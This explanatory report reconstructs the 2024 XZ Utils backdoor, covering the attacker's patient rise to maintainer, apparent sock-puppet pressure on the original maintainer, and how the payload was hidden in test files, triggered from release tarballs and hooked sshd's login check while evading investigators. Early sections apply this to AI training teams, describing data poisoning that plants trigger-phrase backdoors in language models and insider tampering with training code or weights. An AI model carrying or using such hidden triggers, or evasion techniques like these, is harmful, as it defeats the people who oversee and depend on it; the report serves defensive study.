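# The 2024 XZ Utils backdoor and what it predicts about infiltration of AI training teams

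## Background: how a software library reaches servers and how an AI model is trained

The XZ Utils backdoor was malicious code in a free data-compression package that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" began contributing to the package in October 2021, became its co-maintainer, and in February 2024 published a version that would have let the code's author run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating remote logins that used too much processor time. He announced it on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release. By then, the compromised versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. The backdoor's severity rating was 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale.

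Companies that train AI models also give some staff authority to change code and data that few others will read. An infiltrator among them could target the model itself. How similar this is to infiltrating an open-source project depends on who checks what in the project and in a training run.

### XZ Utils and its maintainer

A compression program rewrites a file so that it takes up less space and can later restore it exactly. XZ Utils consists of command-line tools, which people run directly, and a library, liblzma, which other programs load to compress or unpack data. According to its documentation, XZ Utils produces files about 30 per cent smaller than those of gzip, an older tool. Compressing that tightly can be slow, but unpacking is fairly fast, which suits software distribution, where one party compresses a file once and many others unpack it.

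The format spread into the base of Linux for that reason. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the package installers dpkg and rpm include it, and that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, uses it to unpack its own image. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on XZ Utils. That figure shows how common the package is, but the backdoor targeted only one program.

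Lasse Collin designed the .xz format between 2005 and 2008, with some help, and maintained the software from then on. A maintainer has the authority to accept changes and publish releases, and for most of that time Collin was the only one. In June 2022, Collin answered complaints about slow progress by reminding the project's mailing list that this was "an unpaid hobby project" (Russ Cox, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, 2024). Przymus and Durieux report in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) that the project's chat channel had around ten active members, and they think the project appealed to the attacker because it was quiet and had one developer.

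### From a patch to a server

In February 2022, Collin accepted a change from Jia Tan that added checks for missing values to part of liblzma. Jia Tan's early patches look fine to Cox even in hindsight. This change is a useful example to follow because harmful changes reach servers the same way harmless ones do.

The contributor first writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove, and sends it to the project. XZ Utils took patches through a public mailing list until it moved to GitHub, a commercial site that hosts code, in December 2022. Anyone on the list can comment on a patch, but nobody has to. Nobody asks the sender to prove their identity, and many open-source developers never meet.

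The maintainer then reads the patch, perhaps asks for corrections, and merges it into the repository, the public record of the code and every change to it. Each recorded change is called a commit. The maintainer's review is the main human check on an outsider's code before it reaches servers. A person with commit access can change the code directly, without anyone else's approval, unless the project requires a second reviewer, and a project with only one maintainer has none.

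Many projects also check code automatically by compiling every commit and rerunning a set of tests on it. Some add fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of mutated inputs to see whether it crashes. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that these fuzzing runs often last only about ten minutes per change, because developers need quick answers. It also points out that the usual tests cannot detect something like a hard-coded password. The tests check for failures, and a hidden password that works as its author intended doesn't cause one. The tests also depend on the maintainer, who decides which parts of the project they cover.

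When enough changes have accumulated, the maintainer publishes a new version as a release tarball, an archive file with a cryptographic signature. The tarball often differs from the repository, usually for innocent reasons. Software like XZ Utils needs a "configure" script, which checks the computer's setup and determines how to build the program there. A tool generates that script, and as Cox explains in *The xz attack shell script*, developers usually add it only to the tarball, so that people who download the release don't need the tool. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, regards the difference as a feature. Malka (2025) quotes that view in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* but objects to its implications, because letting maintainers add files forces everyone downstream to trust them to do so honestly.

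GitHub also generates archives from the repository for each release. XZ Utils offered those alongside four archives that the maintainer uploaded by hand, and many distributions built from the uploaded ones. The signature on such a file identifies who made it but is no evidence about its contents. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both backdoored tarballs. Checking the signatures would therefore have found nothing wrong, and nobody was responsible for comparing the tarballs with the repository.

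The next step is the distribution, an organisation such as Debian or Fedora that packages thousands of programs into one operating system. A packager there fetches the tarball, builds the program from it and uploads the result. Debian's *Managing Packages* calls for basic testing before each upload. Debian is much stricter about who can be a packager. Existing members meet a newcomer in person and check an identity document before they admit that person's signing key. This check establishes who packaged a program, but not who wrote it. Packagers can seldom read all the new code, because they handle many programs and, according to Kokkonis and colleagues, two releases can differ by thousands to millions of lines.

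New software versions enter Debian through an edition called "unstable", move to "testing", and only later become part of the "stable" edition that cautious administrators put on servers. XZ Utils 5.6.0, the first version with the backdoor, came out on 24 February 2024, entered unstable on 26 February and reached testing on 5 March. The delay before stable gives early users time to run into problems, as one did with this backdoor, but nobody has to inspect the code during it.

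Last, the server's administrator installs the update, often automatically. The server checks a signature again, this time to confirm that the package came from the distribution. The server's owner therefore relies on the judgement of Lasse Collin and anyone he has given access to the project, most likely without having heard of them.

### Why a compression library mattered to remote logins

Administrators usually control remote Linux computers through SSH (Secure Shell), which lets them type commands on one machine and run them on another over an encrypted connection. On the server, a program called sshd waits for connections and checks each user's password or cryptographic key. It is part of the free OpenSSH package and runs with the highest privileges on the machine because it has to open sessions for any user. Anyone who can get past sshd's checks, or run code inside it, can control the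 server.

OpenSSH itself does not use liblzma, but Linux distributions introduced a link between them. Most distributions start and supervise background programs with a service manager called systemd, and a program is supposed to notify systemd when it has finished starting. Przymus and Durieux explain that the preferred way is to call sd_notify, a function in the libsystemd library. OpenSSH had no such call, so Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and several others patched their copies of sshd to add one. This linked sshd to liblzma because libsystemd depended on liblzma for purposes unrelated to logins.

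An indirect link like this is enough because of how Linux programs load libraries. A program can include a copy of a library in its own file or load a shared copy when it starts. When the system loads a shared copy of libsystemd, it also loads every library libsystemd needs. So each time sshd started on one of these distributions, the system also loaded liblzma into sshd's memory, where it had sshd's privileges, even if sshd never compressed anything. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not patch sshd, so their versions did not have this link.

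OpenSSH's own source code did not mention liblzma. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, had to explain the connection to security specialists.

The attacker put a backdoor into liblzma. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives its author access or control when a secret condition is met. Kokkonis and colleagues give a much simpler example from 2011. Attackers had tampered with vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, so that anyone who entered a smiley, ":)", as the username got full control of the machine. Unlike an ordinary security flaw, which is an accident that anyone may find and use, a backdoor is deliberate, and its author can restrict it to people who know the secret. In XZ Utils the secret was a private cryptographic key, so other criminals could not have used the backdoor even after learning of it.

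### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers or more. The weights start out random. In pre-training, a program repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is poor at following instructions. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets of sample conversations, ratings by people or other models, and tasks that a program can score. Training code runs both stages, filtering the data, adjusting the weights and determining which answers earn a reward. The company then tests the finished model's abilities, tries to provoke dangerous behaviour, and releases the model either as a service on its own computers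 or by publishing the weights.

Some of these stages are much easier to review than others. Engineers check training code roughly as they do other software, by running automated tests and having colleagues or, increasingly, AI agents read it. Pre-training data is far too large for people to read, so engineers filter it automatically and look at samples. People can read a good part of a post-training set, though models do much of the screening there too. The weights contain no text to read, so reviewers observe how the model behaves or study its internals with methods that are still incomplete.

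Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. It can create a backdoor in the same sense as in ordinary software. For instance, the model might work normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. Someone with enough access could also tamper with the training code or change the weights directly.

### Patient insider tampering

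Patient insider tampering means earning a trusted position through long, genuinely useful work, then using that position's authority to make a hidden malicious change. Przymus and Durieux assembled a dataset of 1,020 commits to XZ Utils, and only eight of Jia Tan's contained malicious code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches, answered users' questions and fixed documentation.

Credential theft is a different problem. In 2021, attackers broke into the server that held the code of PHP, a programming language common on websites, and inserted a backdoor, which developers caught before any official release. The rightful owner of a stolen account may notice work that is not their own. Lins and colleagues recommend stronger logins and signed commits to guard against credential theft. Neither would hinder a patient insider, who logs in with their own password and signs with their own key.

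Freund considered whether someone had stolen Jia Tan's account, but thought this the less likely explanation because the committer had spent weeks on several mailing lists discussing supposed "fixes" for the trouble the backdoor was causing. This is a good argument, since a thief would have had to take over Jia Tan's correspondence as well as the account, without the real Jia Tan objecting.

An employee or maintainer may also start out honest and turn hostile later because of a bribe, a threat or a grievance. Lins and colleagues warn that bribing an existing maintainer may cost less than building up a false one, and see decent pay as a partial defence. A background check at hiring cannot catch someone who turns later, because there is nothing yet to find. It might expose a patient insider, who has something to hide from the first day, if that person uses a false identity. Their work does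 not distinguish the two, because either can make years of good contributions before the harmful one. In the XZ case, the evidence of early intent comes from outside the code, from a handful of apparently invented correspondents who pressed Collin in 2022 to give up control.

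## 2021 to 2023: how "Jia Tan" gained control of the project

Jia Tan gained commit access 14 months after submitting a first patch and released the backdoor almost 14 months later. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* puts the first patch on 29 October 2021 and the first changes that Jia Tan merged directly into the repository on 30 December 2022. Jia Tan first built a release on 18 March 2023 and released the backdoored version on 24 February 2024.

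### The first patches

The GitHub account JiaT75 dates from 26 January 2021, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky. Its owner wrote to the XZ Utils mailing list nine months later.

One of the account's early changes, to an archiving library called libarchive, looks suspicious in hindsight. The patch was supposed to add an error message, but it also replaced a safe text-printing function with an unsafe one (Boehs, 2024, *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*). The libarchive developers merged it without discussion. The patch alone doesn't show whether this was an attempt to plant a weakness or a careless edit.

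Jia Tan's first patch to XZ Utils added a file that sets the project's formatting conventions for text editors. A month later, Jia Tan sent a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which produce an identical program from the same source every time. Collin merged Jia Tan's checks for missing values in February 2022, and by late April he had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. Przymus and Durieux think Jia Tan's early reviews of other people's patches were reasonable even when the code was fairly complicated, so Collin was getting help with work he otherwise did alone.

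### Eight emails in eight weeks

On 19 April 2022, Jia Tan sent a patch that let programs describe compression settings as text. Someone called "Jigar Kumar", who was new to the list, soon complained that users would wait years for the feature. Securelist reprints email headers that date this complaint to 27 April, eight days after the patch, but Cox dates Kumar's first email to 22 April, three days after it.

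On 19 May, another newcomer, "Dennis Ens", asked whether anyone still maintained XZ for Java, a separate version of the software that Collin also looked after. Collin replied the same day and apologised for being slow. He wrote that he had too little time for the work, and that Jia Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and might have a bigger role in future.

Kumar's emails then became harsher. On 7 June, Kumar wrote in Ens's thread that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer" and claimed that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited his ability to care for the project. He again said that Jia Tan might do more. On 14 June, Kumar accused Collin of choking the project and asked why he was delaying a change of maintainer.

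A week later, Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, told him to be aware of his limits, and suggested that he give up either the C version or the Java version. On 22 June, Kumar asked Jia Tan about the April patch, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" On 29 June, Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was in progress.

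Securelist reprints eight emails from Kumar and Ens, sent between 27 April and 22 June. Their complaints put pressure on Collin to deal with the slow reviewing, and Jia Tan's patches and reviews offered him a way to do so. Jia Tan never had to ask for the maintainer's job in public. Ens also wrote of what "the community desires". Przymus and Durieux counted only 29 active users on the mailing list before this period, so two people could pass for a community. Collin had mentioned his health to explain the delays, and Ens used it as a reason for him to step aside.

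Accepting help was sensible given what Collin knew. He had told the list that he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer, but that the person would need skill, time and a lasting interest in this software. Jia Tan appeared to have all three. Przymus and Durieux describe the dilemma a maintainer faces here, since suspicion may drive useful volunteers away but accepting their work too readily leaves the project exposed. Collin also did not hand over everything at once, and another six months passed before Jia Tan merged changes directly.

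Cox concludes that the pressure worked, but it may only have hastened a promotion that Jia Tan's work would have earned anyway. Collin first wrote of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, 19 days before anyone on the list demanded a new maintainer. By then he had received Kumar's two April complaints and a polite question from Ens. The private conversations between Collin and Jia Tan might show why Collin promoted him, but Przymus and Durieux had no access to them. Collin, writing as Larhzu, has promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases but has declined to estimate when he will finish it.

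### Were the complainers sock puppets?

A sock puppet is a false identity used to make one party's view look like that of several independent people. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts in this case, such as a shared login, so the evidence that they were sock puppets is circumstantial.

The journalist Brian Krebs, whom Cox cites, observed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in the lists of stolen accounts that criminals publish after data breaches. An address used regularly for years tends to turn up in at least one such list. Securelist adds that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens all used free email services and similar combinations of names and digits, and that their messages contain similar spelling and grammar mistakes.

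A similar campaign followed in March 2024. An account named "Hans Jansen" asked Debian to adopt the backdoored version, and other accounts with little history and names ending in digits supported the request. Molly, a system administrator at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought the coordination was consistent with how sock-puppet networks are used on social media (The Intercept, 2024).

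Most of these signs have innocent explanations on their own. People add digits to an address when the plain name is taken, and some keep a separate address for mailing lists. Newcomers to a project often disappear. Przymus and Durieux count eight new users on the XZ list during this phase, six of whom were active only then. Only two newcomers pressed Collin, so at least four others left without doing so. Ens also wrote to the list again in March 2024 to compare the speed of the Java and C versions, which either a real Java user or someone maintaining a false identity might do.

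Even a request for the backdoored version could be innocent. At about the same time, an employee of 1Password, the password manager company, asked another project to upgrade to that version. After the company contacted Boehs, he accepted that this was just unfortunate timing.

In one of Securelist's three possible accounts of the case, Jia Tan earned the position honestly, Kumar and Ens complained by coincidence, and a small team manipulated Jia Tan into adding the backdoor in early 2024. This is possible, but it requires two apparently untraceable strangers to have independently called for the change that later enabled the attack.

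Kumar was very probably a sock puppet, and Ens probably was too, though the evidence for Ens is weaker. Kumar's first complaint was about a patch of Jia Tan's that was about a week old, and the last urged Jia Tan to merge the patch without waiting for Collin. Ens asked mainly about Java and never mentioned Jia Tan in the emails that Securelist reprints.

### Authority beyond the code

Jia Tan was speaking for the project before gaining commit access. In September 2022, Jia Tan told the mailing list what version 5.4.0 would contain and when to expect it. On 30 November, Collin named Jia Tan as a maintainer in the project's documentation and replaced his own personal address for bug reports with a shared one that forwarded to both of them.

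Przymus and Durieux report that Jia Tan created the project's organisation account on GitHub on 12 December, and so owned it. This is hard to reconcile with Cox's record that the organisation added Jia Tan as a member on 28 October. In both versions, Jia Tan could write to the repository by the end of the year.

Boehs dated Jia Tan's first merge to 7 January 2023 and took it as a sign that Collin fully trusted them by then. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) found an earlier one in the records. In December 2022, Jia Tan merged one of their own pull requests (patches submitted through GitHub) without anyone else reviewing it.

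Jia Tan next gained control over releases. Collin built version 5.4.1 on 11 January 2023, and Jia Tan built 5.4.2 in March. Przymus and Durieux credit Jia Tan with a release as early as 13 December 2022, whereas Cox credits releases to whoever tagged the version and built the files. Who built the release tarball matters most for this attack.

Two days after that March release, Jia Tan changed the project's settings at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, so that its bug reports went to Jia Tan. Boehs notes that Collin had been the main contact. In July, Jia Tan turned off the service's testing of ifunc, a feature that Hans Jansen's patches had introduced in June and that the backdoor later used. Jia Tan cited a technical conflict, and Cox allows that the change may have been innocent.

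Przymus and Durieux found a similar change on GitHub, where Jia Tan set up a problem-reporting form that gave their own address instead of Collin's. Whoever receives such reports learns first when a user notices something odd, and can decide how quickly to respond. Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's commits in notes on Tukaani, the project's own site, and recalled disagreeing with Jia Tan about how long to keep security reports private. Collin thought 21 to 30 days was appropriate, but Jia Tan wanted to keep the existing 90. Many companies use 90 days, so Jia Tan's preference would not have looked strange.

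On 19 January 2024, Jia Tan moved the XZ Utils website to GitHub's hosting service and so gained control of its pages. According to Przymus and Durieux, a suggestion from an account without a credible history prompted the move. Collin, writing as Larhzu, stated that Jia Tan had access only to what GitHub hosted, and never to the main Tukaani website or the repositories on Collin's own server. Collin could therefore move the project back to its old addresses after the discovery of the backdoor.

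Jia Tan's standing was still rising after the backdoor's release. On 20 March 2024, Collin, in *[PATCH 01/11] MAINTAINERS*, proposed adding himself and Jia Tan to the Linux kernel's list of maintainers for XZ Embedded, a small version of the decompression code that is part of the kernel. Collin explained that he had maintained it since 2010 but had forgotten to list himself, and that Jia Tan was now the other maintainer. Jia Tan had reviewed the patch.

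A listing tells kernel developers who to consult about particular files, but does not let the listed person change the kernel at will. Cox sees no sign of bad intent on Collin's part, but thinks the position would have given Jia Tan useful leverage for later work. Collin reports that the XZ Embedded repository never contained anything malicious.

### How much useful work Jia Tan did

Published figures for Jia Tan's output differ mainly because they count different things. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) provides one set, comparing Jia Tan's changes with Collin's.

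| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 276 | Commits to XZ Utils recorded under Jia Tan's main email address | Boehs |
| 697 | Changes to individual files in XZ Utils, January 2022 to June 2024; a commit that alters five files counts five times | Welsh and colleagues |
| Over 500 | Patches to several GitHub projects, including XZ Utils | Securelist |
| 24 | Pull requests to XZ Utils that Jia Tan merged without anyone else's review | Nealon |

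Welsh and colleagues count 1,973 file changes by Collin in the same period, so he had not abandoned the project. His changes were smaller, averaging 47 added or deleted lines per file compared with Jia Tan's 132. At those averages, each of them added or deleted about 92,000 lines in total.

Line counts exaggerate Jia Tan's share of the difficult work. Przymus and Durieux found that documentation and translations made up more of Jia Tan's contribution than source code did. They suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation or copied text from other projects, because one person was unlikely to know so many languages. In his notes for Tukaani, Collin gives a more ordinary explanation for many of the edits, which is that the translated text often needed different spacing to line up. He judged the translation files to be fine.

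Commit counts can also mislead, because the name on a commit does not always identify who wrote the code. Collin recalls that he and Jia Tan sometimes agreed to record joint work under one name. A January 2024 commit under Jia Tan's name added support for a type of processor, but Collin had written almost all of the commit's main file.

Collin's notes are the best evidence of the quality of Jia Tan's commits, because he knew the code and had reason to look hard for sabotage. He leaves out trivial changes and GitHub configuration files, and marks most of the remaining commits simply "OK". He praises two large, complex changes to the decompression code that Jia Tan made at his request. The first commit he identifies as preparation for the backdoor dates from January 2024, more than a year after Jia Tan gained commit access.

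The notes also record plenty of ordinary mistakes. Jia Tan wrote a test that leaked memory and broke a compiler check through a copying error. A fix for a rare problem in January 2023 caused a new problem, which took the two of them several attempts to repair that November. Jia Tan could also be stubborn, and kept asking for additions to the library until Collin, who considered them useless, gave in.

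Collin was still reviewing much of this work in 2023, but Jia Tan could commit changes without waiting for him. In May, a faulty change reached the main version of the code because Collin's comment in their chat came slightly too late. Jia Tan reversed it in the next commit. The mistake was harmless, but it showed that Collin's review had become only advisory.

### Could anyone have told the difference at the time?

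Przymus and Durieux list some behaviour that looks suspicious in retrospect, including rapid changes in Jia Tan's apparent expertise and the unusual amount of time spent on the project. They conclude that such behaviour is often indistinguishable from that of a skilled, enthusiastic volunteer. They also acknowledge that hindsight may have influenced their reading.

The dates support their conclusion. All eight malicious commits came in 2024, so Collin could not have found any of them when he granted commit access in 2022. Welsh and colleagues are more hopeful that combining signs such as commit size, timing and tone could expose an attacker. However, they found the largest changes around the time Jia Tan inserted the backdoor, long after gaining control.

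To compare Jia Tan with other volunteers, Nealon searched the records of XZ Utils and 19 similar projects for people who had merged their own pull requests without review. Of the 1,996 people who had submitted a pull request, 40 had done so. Four of them, including Jia Tan, were fairly recent arrivals who had started doing this within two years of their first commit.

The first commit by Jia Tan that Nealon found dates from January 2022, and Jia Tan first merged a pull request without review 10 months later. A contributor to PCRE2, a text-searching library, did so after two months and went on to merge 43 pull requests without review, compared with Jia Tan's 24. Nealon found no sign that the PCRE2 contributor was malicious, though this person would have looked more suspicious than Jia Tan if judged by speed and volume alone.

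The other three differed from Jia Tan in that more was known about who they were. The PCRE2 contributor worked for a large American technology company and became the main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person. Another had contributed to PCRE2 long before it moved to GitHub, and the third had an email address at the same company as the project's maintainer. Jia Tan's known dealings with Collin took place by email and online chat.

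## February and March 2024: how the backdoor was hidden and what it did

Jia Tan controlled both the repository and the releases, and split the backdoor between them. The repository contained the harmful code disguised as test files, but nothing there would run it. The release tarballs also contained the instructions for extracting it. Reading every change in the repository would not have revealed those instructions, and anyone who read them in a tarball would have had to decode the test files to see what the instructions did.

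### Harmful code among the test files

A compression library needs sample files for its tests, including some that are deliberately damaged to check how the program handles them. These files are binary, so they are unreadable in a text editor. Long before Jia Tan arrived, a note in the XZ Utils test folder explained that people had made many of the files by hand, byte by byte, and that no better "source code" for them existed. Cox, in *The xz attack shell script*, calls this a fact of life for such libraries. A reviewer therefore had no readable original to compare with a new test file.

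On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added several test files, two of which carried the attack. One of those two, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, was labelled as a damaged file with three sections, the middle one corrupt. The label was accurate, but the damage was reversible because Jia Tan had only swapped a few byte values, such as tabs for spaces and hyphens for underscores. Swapping them back produced a valid compressed file containing a short script (a list of commands for a computer to carry out).

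The other file, good-large_compressed.lzma, unpacked without errors. Its contents alternated between 1,024 bytes of filler and 2,048 bytes of apparent noise. The security researcher Gynvael Coldwind (2024) found that the opening filler was the letter A repeated. A reader of Coldwind's analysis wondered whether the pattern was meant to resemble a test of how xz handles a mixture of compressible and incompressible data. Removing the filler left the noise, which contained a longer script and the payload, the compiled code that would run on servers. Jia Tan had disguised the script with a simple substitution cipher and the payload with a stronger cipher.

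Freund wrote that version 5.6.0 did not use these files in any test, which might have made an attentive reviewer suspicious. But Collin's review for Tukaani indicates that the project's test program selects files by patterns in their names, so adding a file to the folder is enough to make the program try to decompress it. Collin knows the test program better, and if he is right, the two files also worked as ordinary test files.

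### The instructions in the tarball

The trigger, as Collin calls it, was in a file named build-to-host.m4. Files of this type help generate the "configure" script and, like that script, normally appear only in the tarball. The Free Software Foundation publishes a legitimate build-to-host.m4. Jia Tan's copy had a higher version number, a newer copyright year and extra lines of dense code. Cox thought the changes would have looked fairly plausible to anyone comparing the two copies.

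On 15 February, nine days before the release, Jia Tan added the file's name to the project's ignore list, which tells the version-control program which files to leave out. Lins and colleagues count this as an essential step in the attack because it kept the trigger out of the public repository. Collin considers the entry correct in itself, since the build tools create a file of that name along with several similar ones. A reviewer therefore had no reason to object to it.

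Richard Jones (2024), a Red Hat developer who worked on Fedora's xz package, doubts that Fedora would have found the problem even after days of inspecting the tarball. Reviewing the repository's changes could not have revealed the trigger. Comparing the tarball with the repository would have revealed it, but among other generated files that were legitimate.

### From test file to library

When a packager built the program from the tarball, the attack proceeded in five steps.

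1. The configure stage ran the trigger, which searched the test folder for a file containing a five-letter word between two rows of hash signs. The trigger therefore never had to mention the corrupt file by name.
2. The trigger reversed the byte swap, unpacked the short script and ran it.
3. The short script removed the filler from the large file, decoded the longer script and ran that.
4. The longer script added lines to the build instructions for liblzma. It scattered them, so that nobody would see them all together.
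5. When the computer compiled liblzma, those lines ran the scripts again. This time the longer script decrypted the payload, combined it with a slightly altered copy of a real source file, and deleted its temporary files.

All of this used standard command-line tools that a build machine would already have. One of them was xz itself, so the packager's existing, clean copy of xz unpacked the backdoor that was built into the new version.

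### Which builds received the backdoor

The longer script stopped silently unless the build met several conditions. The target had to be Linux on an x86-64 processor, the usual type in servers and PCs, because the payload was machine code for that processor. The build also had to use the standard GNU compiler and linker, and it had to be part of making a Debian package or an RPM package, the format that Fedora and Red Hat use.

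Freund thinks the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A developer who downloaded the tarball and compiled it by hand would have got a clean library and might well have concluded that the release was fine.

The conditions also mean that a system could have the compromised version without a working backdoor. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists Arch Linux and Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on Macs, among the systems that distributed the compromised package. Neither builds Debian or RPM packages, so the script would have stopped before adding the payload.

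### Hiding from investigators on a running system

Once a backdoored liblzma was on a server, every program that loaded the library also ran the first part of the payload. The payload continued only if the program was sshd and seemed to be running under normal conditions.

Freund worked out several of these checks by experiment. When a Linux program starts, it receives a set of named settings called its environment. One of them, TERM, describes the terminal window. It is normally present when a person starts the program by typing a command, but absent when systemd starts sshd in the background. The backdoor stayed inactive if TERM was present, so an investigator who started sshd by hand would have seen nothing unusual, as happened to Freund at first. The backdoor also stopped if it found settings that developers use to trace how libraries load, and it detected some debuggers, which are tools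 for pausing a program and inspecting its memory.

The security company Kaspersky found another condition, which Securelist's *XZ backdoor story* describes as a kill switch. The backdoor did nothing if the environment contained a particular setting with a long, meaningless name and value. Anyone who knew the setting could have used it to protect their own machines.

The payload was also hard to read. Investigators often begin by searching a suspicious file for revealing text, such as the names of functions it uses, but this one contained none. It converted the names it came across into numbers and compared those with a built-in table. According to Securelist's later *Hook analysis*, it rebuilt the attacker's public key by examining 456 of its own machine instructions, each representing one bit.

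### "Hans Jansen" and the ifunc feature

To interfere with logins, the payload had to run while sshd was still starting. A feature called ifunc, short for "indirect function", made this possible.

Liblzma calculates checksums, numbers used to detect whether a file is damaged. Newer processors have special instructions that speed this up. With ifunc, a library can include a fast and a slow version of the same function, and a small piece of code called a resolver chooses between them when a program loads the library. The resolver in liblzma checked which instructions the processor supported by calling a function named __get_cpuid. The malicious build replaced this with a call to _get_cpuid, a function in the payload whose name has one fewer underscore. It returned the correct processor information but also started the backdoor.

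"Hans Jansen" sent the patches that introduced ifunc on 22 June 2023. Collin reworked the last one, and Jia Tan merged it. Cox allows in his *Timeline of the xz open source attack* that the change could have been an innocent speed improvement. Przymus and Durieux also consider the question open, noting that the patches required specific expertise and that the account's GitHub activity stopped abruptly afterwards. Hans Jansen's later request to Debian could also have been innocent, since an honest author might want a distribution to adopt fixes for a feature they had written. However, Cox found no other trace of this person on the internet, so the identity more likely belonged to the attacker.

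The backdoor may not have needed ifunc. A message on Openwall's security mailing list (2024) suggests that a more common way of running code at start-up might have worked as well, and that ifunc may have served as a covert flag. Jia Tan had a technical excuse for turning ifunc off in Google's fuzzing service, and the malicious script added nothing to a build without ifunc, so the service would never test a backdoored copy. The packaging condition weakens this theory, because a fuzzing build does not produce a Debian or RPM package and would have been clean anyway. However, the attacker may not have settled on that condition by July 2023, when Jia Tan turned ifunc off in the service.

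### Redirecting the login check

A program that uses functions from other libraries keeps a table of their locations in memory. Anyone who can change an entry in the table can make the program run different code without altering the program, so many systems fill in the whole table when a program starts and then make it read-only. Resolvers run while the table is being filled in, so the payload could act before the table became read-only.

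The payload was searching for the table entry for RSA_public_decrypt, a function in a separate cryptographic library. sshd calls this function to check the signature when someone logs in with an RSA key, a common type of cryptographic key. The entry was not yet filled in when liblzma's resolvers ran, so the payload attached itself to an auditing feature of the system's loader, which normally notifies developers' tools each time the loader finds a function. When the loader reached RSA_public_decrypt, the payload put the location of its own code into the table and then detached itself. Searching sshd's memory for everything this required was slow, and Freund noticed the delay.

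From then on, sshd ran the attacker's code whenever it checked an RSA signature.

### What the holder of the private key could do

These cryptographic keys come in pairs. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The payload included a public key, and only the attacker had the private key.

Someone who logs in with an RSA key sends the server a very long number that forms part of the key. An attacker can choose this number freely, and here it was used to carry an encrypted command. The backdoor decrypted the number and checked the signature inside. If the signature was wrong or missing, the backdoor passed the request to the real function, and the login continued as usual.

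The signature also covered a fingerprint of the server's own key, so a researcher who recorded one of the attacker's commands could not have learned what it did by replaying it to another server.

Over the following weeks, researchers learned more about what the commands did. On 31 March, Patrakov (2024) passed on a preliminary analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, which found that the backdoor executed commands and did not merely bypass the password check. According to a message in The Mail Archive, on 6 April a researcher called "blasty" also found a way to open interactive sessions. Securelist's *Hook analysis* then showed that the backdoor's owner could run any command with full control of the machine before logging in, or log in with any username and password. The owner could also make sshd accept a fake key.

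The backdoor could also falsify the server's log by suppressing most messages about the connection and changing reports of a successful login into reports of a failed one. Servers on the public internet constantly record failed logins, so an administrator would probably have ignored this one.

The backdoor did not contact the attacker or send out data by itself, so the attacker would have had to connect to each target. Kaspersky's analysts told a reader that servers were safe if they were not running sshd or if their sshd was not reachable from the internet.

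### The Valgrind errors and the false fix

The checks for sshd had to run in every program that loaded liblzma, so a mistake in them could show up in any of those programs.

On 4 March 2024, nine days after the release of 5.6.0, Scott (2024), in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so*, reported that about 130 of roughly 1,000 tests for the monitoring software Performance Co-Pilot had started to fail on Fedora's development edition. Valgrind, a tool that monitors a program's memory use as it runs, had detected code in liblzma writing outside the memory it was supposed to use. Freund later explained that the backdoor relied on a wrong assumption about how a program's working memory was laid out.

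Jones could not reproduce the errors at first, but by the afternoon he had reproduced them with a test program that only loaded liblzma. The error report included _get_cpuid, the entry point to the backdoor, but that name is almost identical to the name of a normal function. Since the problem seemed to involve ifunc, Jones rebuilt Fedora's package with ifunc turned off. This also removed the backdoor, though nobody at Fedora knew there was one. Fedora then reported the bug to the maintainer, Jia Tan, as distributions normally do.

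A genuine ifunc bug had also been crashing programs on Gentoo since the day of the release. Jia Tan committed two real fixes for it on 5 March. On 8 March, Jia Tan made another commit and presented it as the solution to the Valgrind errors. Cox calls it a misdirection. After the backdoor was discovered, the developer Mark Wielaard read the commit and wrote in Scott's bug report that it sounded somewhat plausible, and that he doubted he would have found it suspicious. Valgrind does have trouble with ifunc in some cases, so it was reasonable to suspect a false alarm.

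By Wielaard's account, Jia Tan made the real repair about an hour later by replacing the two test files that contained the attack. Jia Tan said that the originals came from random data on his own computer and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them more easily, which sounded like better practice. Collin's list of backdoor commits also includes a new test that used the corrupt file, which gave the file a more visible purpose.

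Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Jones recorded in the bug report that the misleading commit had fixed the problem, and Fedora's development edition received the new version within two hours, with ifunc turned back on. Fedora had tested whether the errors stopped, and they had, but not for the reason Jia Tan gave. Fedora 40 was already in its beta phase and kept 5.6.0 with ifunc off, which Jones called luck.

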